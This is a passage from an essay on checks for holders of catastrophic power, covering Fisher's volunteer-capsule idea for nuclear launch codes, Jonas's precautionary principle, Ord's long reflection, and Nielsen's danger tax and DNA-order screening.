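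Fisher wanted the president to understand what death is before ordering millions of deaths. His idea uses one of the biases that Persson and Savulescu describe, since a president may feel far more about the person in the room than about statistics.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments from the early 1960s give some support to Fisher's psychological claim. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the victim was in another room and mostly silent, 65% of participants continued to the highest level. This fell to 40% when the victim was in the same room, and to 30% when participants had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. Each group had only 40 people, and the participants were obeying orders, whereas a president would be giving them. Still, fewer people were willing to continue when the victim was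 closer, which is the effect Fisher's proposal relies on.

Less encouragingly, almost a third continued even while holding down the victim's hand. Fisher's device would work best on the presidents least likely to start a nuclear war, because a decent president might be unable to kill the volunteer under any circumstances, while a ruthless one might do it with little hesitation.

When Fisher suggested this to friends in the Pentagon, they were horrified. They said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that he might never push the button. If one visible death is enough to change a president's mind about killing millions, distance had probably already distorted his judgement. But the objection has some merit, because most people couldn't perform surgery on their own child even if it was necessary, and their reluctance wouldn't show that the operation was a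 mistake.

The Pentagon's objection doesn't apply to a red button, because there is never a good reason to press it. For a nuclear arsenal, the strength of the objection depends on the kind of launch. A president considering a first strike has time to think, and an extra reason to hesitate is probably good for everyone. But deterrence requires enemies to believe that the president would retaliate. Under Fisher's rule, an enemy might be tempted to attack if it thought the president was too squeamish to kill the volunteer, though that would be an enormous gamble.

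The rule would improve the holder's judgement and make pressing the button less attractive, but the other three requirements would still depend on trust. Someone has to guard the volunteer, because anyone willing to commit one murder could take the code. Someone also has to keep the rule in force, and a president who disliked it could try to have the capsule removed on his first day in office. No government has adopted the proposal.

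### Giving the worse forecast more weight

Fisher hoped that a president would feel the consequences of a decision, while the philosopher Hans Jonas was concerned with consequences that people can't foresee. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he argued that when experts disagree about the long-term effects of a powerful technology, decision makers should give more weight to the prediction of doom than to the prediction of bliss.

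Jonas gave two main reasons. First, the effects of modern technology are large and build up quickly, so people may notice a mistake too late to correct it. Second, although people may gamble with their own interests, nobody has the right to risk humanity's existence, however great the potential gain.

*Wisdom Gap* (2012), a short Stanford Magazine article on nuclear risk, makes a point similar to the first reason. For 99.9% of its history, humanity could wait for direct evidence of a mistake before changing its ways. This produced disasters such as the world wars, but none that threatened the species. People have therefore learned from experience that trial and error works, a lesson that is now dangerous.

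Jonas's rule would improve judgement, particularly when any of several people can act alone. In that situation, known as the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and demanding stronger evidence of safety counteracts that optimism. Suppose that one invention in 100 would end civilisation, and that experts always recognise it but also wrongly condemn a tenth of the harmless ones. Someone who followed Jonas would give up about ten harmless inventions for each catastrophe avoided, which would be well worth doing.

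The bargain is much worse if one of the ten was a vaccine that would have stopped a later plague. Refusing a technology can also lead to disaster, and the rule gives no clear answer when every option might end badly. Petrov faced something like this in 1983. If he dismissed the satellite warning, he might be ignoring a real American attack, and if he reported it, his own side might start a nuclear war by mistake. A frightened commander could cite Jonas's principle for either decision. To choose, the commander would have to estimate how likely each disaster was and how bad it would be.

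The rule also leaves open who decides which forecasts are serious. Anyone can invent a prediction of doom, and a government could use one to ban whatever it disliked. Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices he thought necessary, and he saw advantages in a well-informed tyranny with good intentions. Such a tyranny is very close to the guardianship Dahl opposed. Citizens would give up the ability to remove whoever holds destructive power, in the hope of getting better judgement.

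### Power without wisdom

Toby Ord describes this as a problem for humanity as a whole. His main claim is the title of his essay, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he compares humanity to an adolescent whose strength has grown faster than its judgement and self-control.

Comparing a civilisation to a teenager can be misleading, because teenagers usually mature without anyone planning it, and no law of nature makes civilisations do the same. Wisdom is hard to measure, but spending gives a rough indication. Ord reports that the body supporting the international ban on biological weapons had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. He is also confident that humanity spends more on ice cream than on making sure its technologies do not destroy it. These comparisons leave out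 much ordinary safety work, but they are good evidence that governments have not taken the danger very seriously.

Ord's long-term plan has three stages. Humanity would first reach "existential security", in which the risk of permanent ruin is low and stays low. It would then begin a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best. It would make irreversible choices only after this reflection, which Ord thinks could take centuries. Most people would carry on with their lives during that time, but anyone could join the debate.

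The main argument for waiting is that people have often been confident in moral views that now look terrible. Many educated people once defended slavery, for example, and we have no reason to think that our generation is the first without such blind spots. A civilisation that settled its whole future now might make its present mistakes permanent. This supports patience about irreversible choices, though it doesn't show that people would eventually agree, or that they would agree on the right view.

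The economist Robin Hanson objects that preventing everybody from making irreversible changes for so long would take a very powerful world government. That government would also decide when the reflection ended, and it might never want to end it. The succession figures apply here too. If the power to end the reflection changed hands every eight years, and each choice of a new holder had a 1% chance of going badly wrong, a 400-year reflection would have a 61% chance of reaching its end.

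Ord puts security before reflection, so he doesn't claim that reflection would get humanity through its present danger. The long reflection would improve the judgement of a society that had already met the other four requirements. The idea's most useful lesson for a society that hasn't met them is to avoid giving anyone a power that later generations can't take back.

### Making safety pay

Nielsen wants institutions that work with people as they are. He notes that a society tends to get what it rewards with success, so pursuing one's own success should also make the world safer. Ideally, even sociopaths acting only for themselves would serve the common good.

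Nielsen concludes that markets supply safety well when customers can quickly see a danger and are themselves harmed by it. The de Havilland Comet, for example, was the first commercial jet airliner, and three of them crashed in the first year. Its sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned to build much safer planes.

They do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to see or falls on other people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. This solved the problem for customers, but decades passed before anyone understood that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Governments then agreed to phase them out. It helped that Du Pont, the largest producer, had started looking for substitutes more than ten years earlier and could expect to profit from selling them.

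The phase-out of CFCs is encouraging, because governments and companies dealt with a global danger without needing people to become better first. But there was a replacement for CFCs, and the damage developed over decades. Lawmakers could measure the hole in the ozone layer, just as rival manufacturers could study the wreckage of the Comet airliner. The first accident with a red button would leave nobody to learn from it.

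Nielsen suggests a danger tax, which would make developers pay in advance for the expected harm of a risky technology. They must pay in advance because if the technology killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue them. Suppose a project has one chance in 100,000 of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll is 80,000 deaths, and if the government values each life at $1 million, the tax is $80 billion. Few companies would go ahead at that price, and most would pay a great deal for research that could show the risk was lower.

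The difficulty with a danger tax is agreeing on its size. In the forecasting tournament Clancy used, the experts' estimate of extinction risk from engineered pathogens was about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. If the higher estimate implied a tax of $80 billion, the lower one would imply about $570 million. Estimates vary widely even for carbon emissions, which scientists can measure. Nielsen notes that the official American estimate of the harm from one tonne went from about $50 under Obama to less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. Companies facing a danger tax would lobby hard for the lower figure.

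Better incentives would make ordinary holders of destructive power less willing to take risks, and could keep some capabilities from being built at all. They would barely affect the apocalyptic residual, since a tax does not deter someone who expects to die with everyone else. For these people, Nielsen turns to monitoring. Companies that make roughly 80% of the world's synthetic DNA have agreed to check customers and orders for dangerous sequences. An attacker can still buy from the other 20%, though a law could require those companies to make the same checks.

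Monitoring also creates new holders of destructive power. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army researcher who worked on defences against anthrax and had helped with the investigation. Ivins died before a trial, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his training and his anthrax from government work meant to protect the public.

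Nielsen admits in his earlier notes that he struggles with how to align a free society with safer technology. One of his more concrete examples is screening DNA orders while they are encrypted, so that the screeners cannot read a customer's research. Companies would also keep encrypted records of their orders. If a new disease appeared, investigators could check its genetic sequence against these records, and an outside authority could unlock any matching record to identify the customer. This would protect both privacy and safety much better than today's readable records do, but the public would still have to trust whoever held the key.
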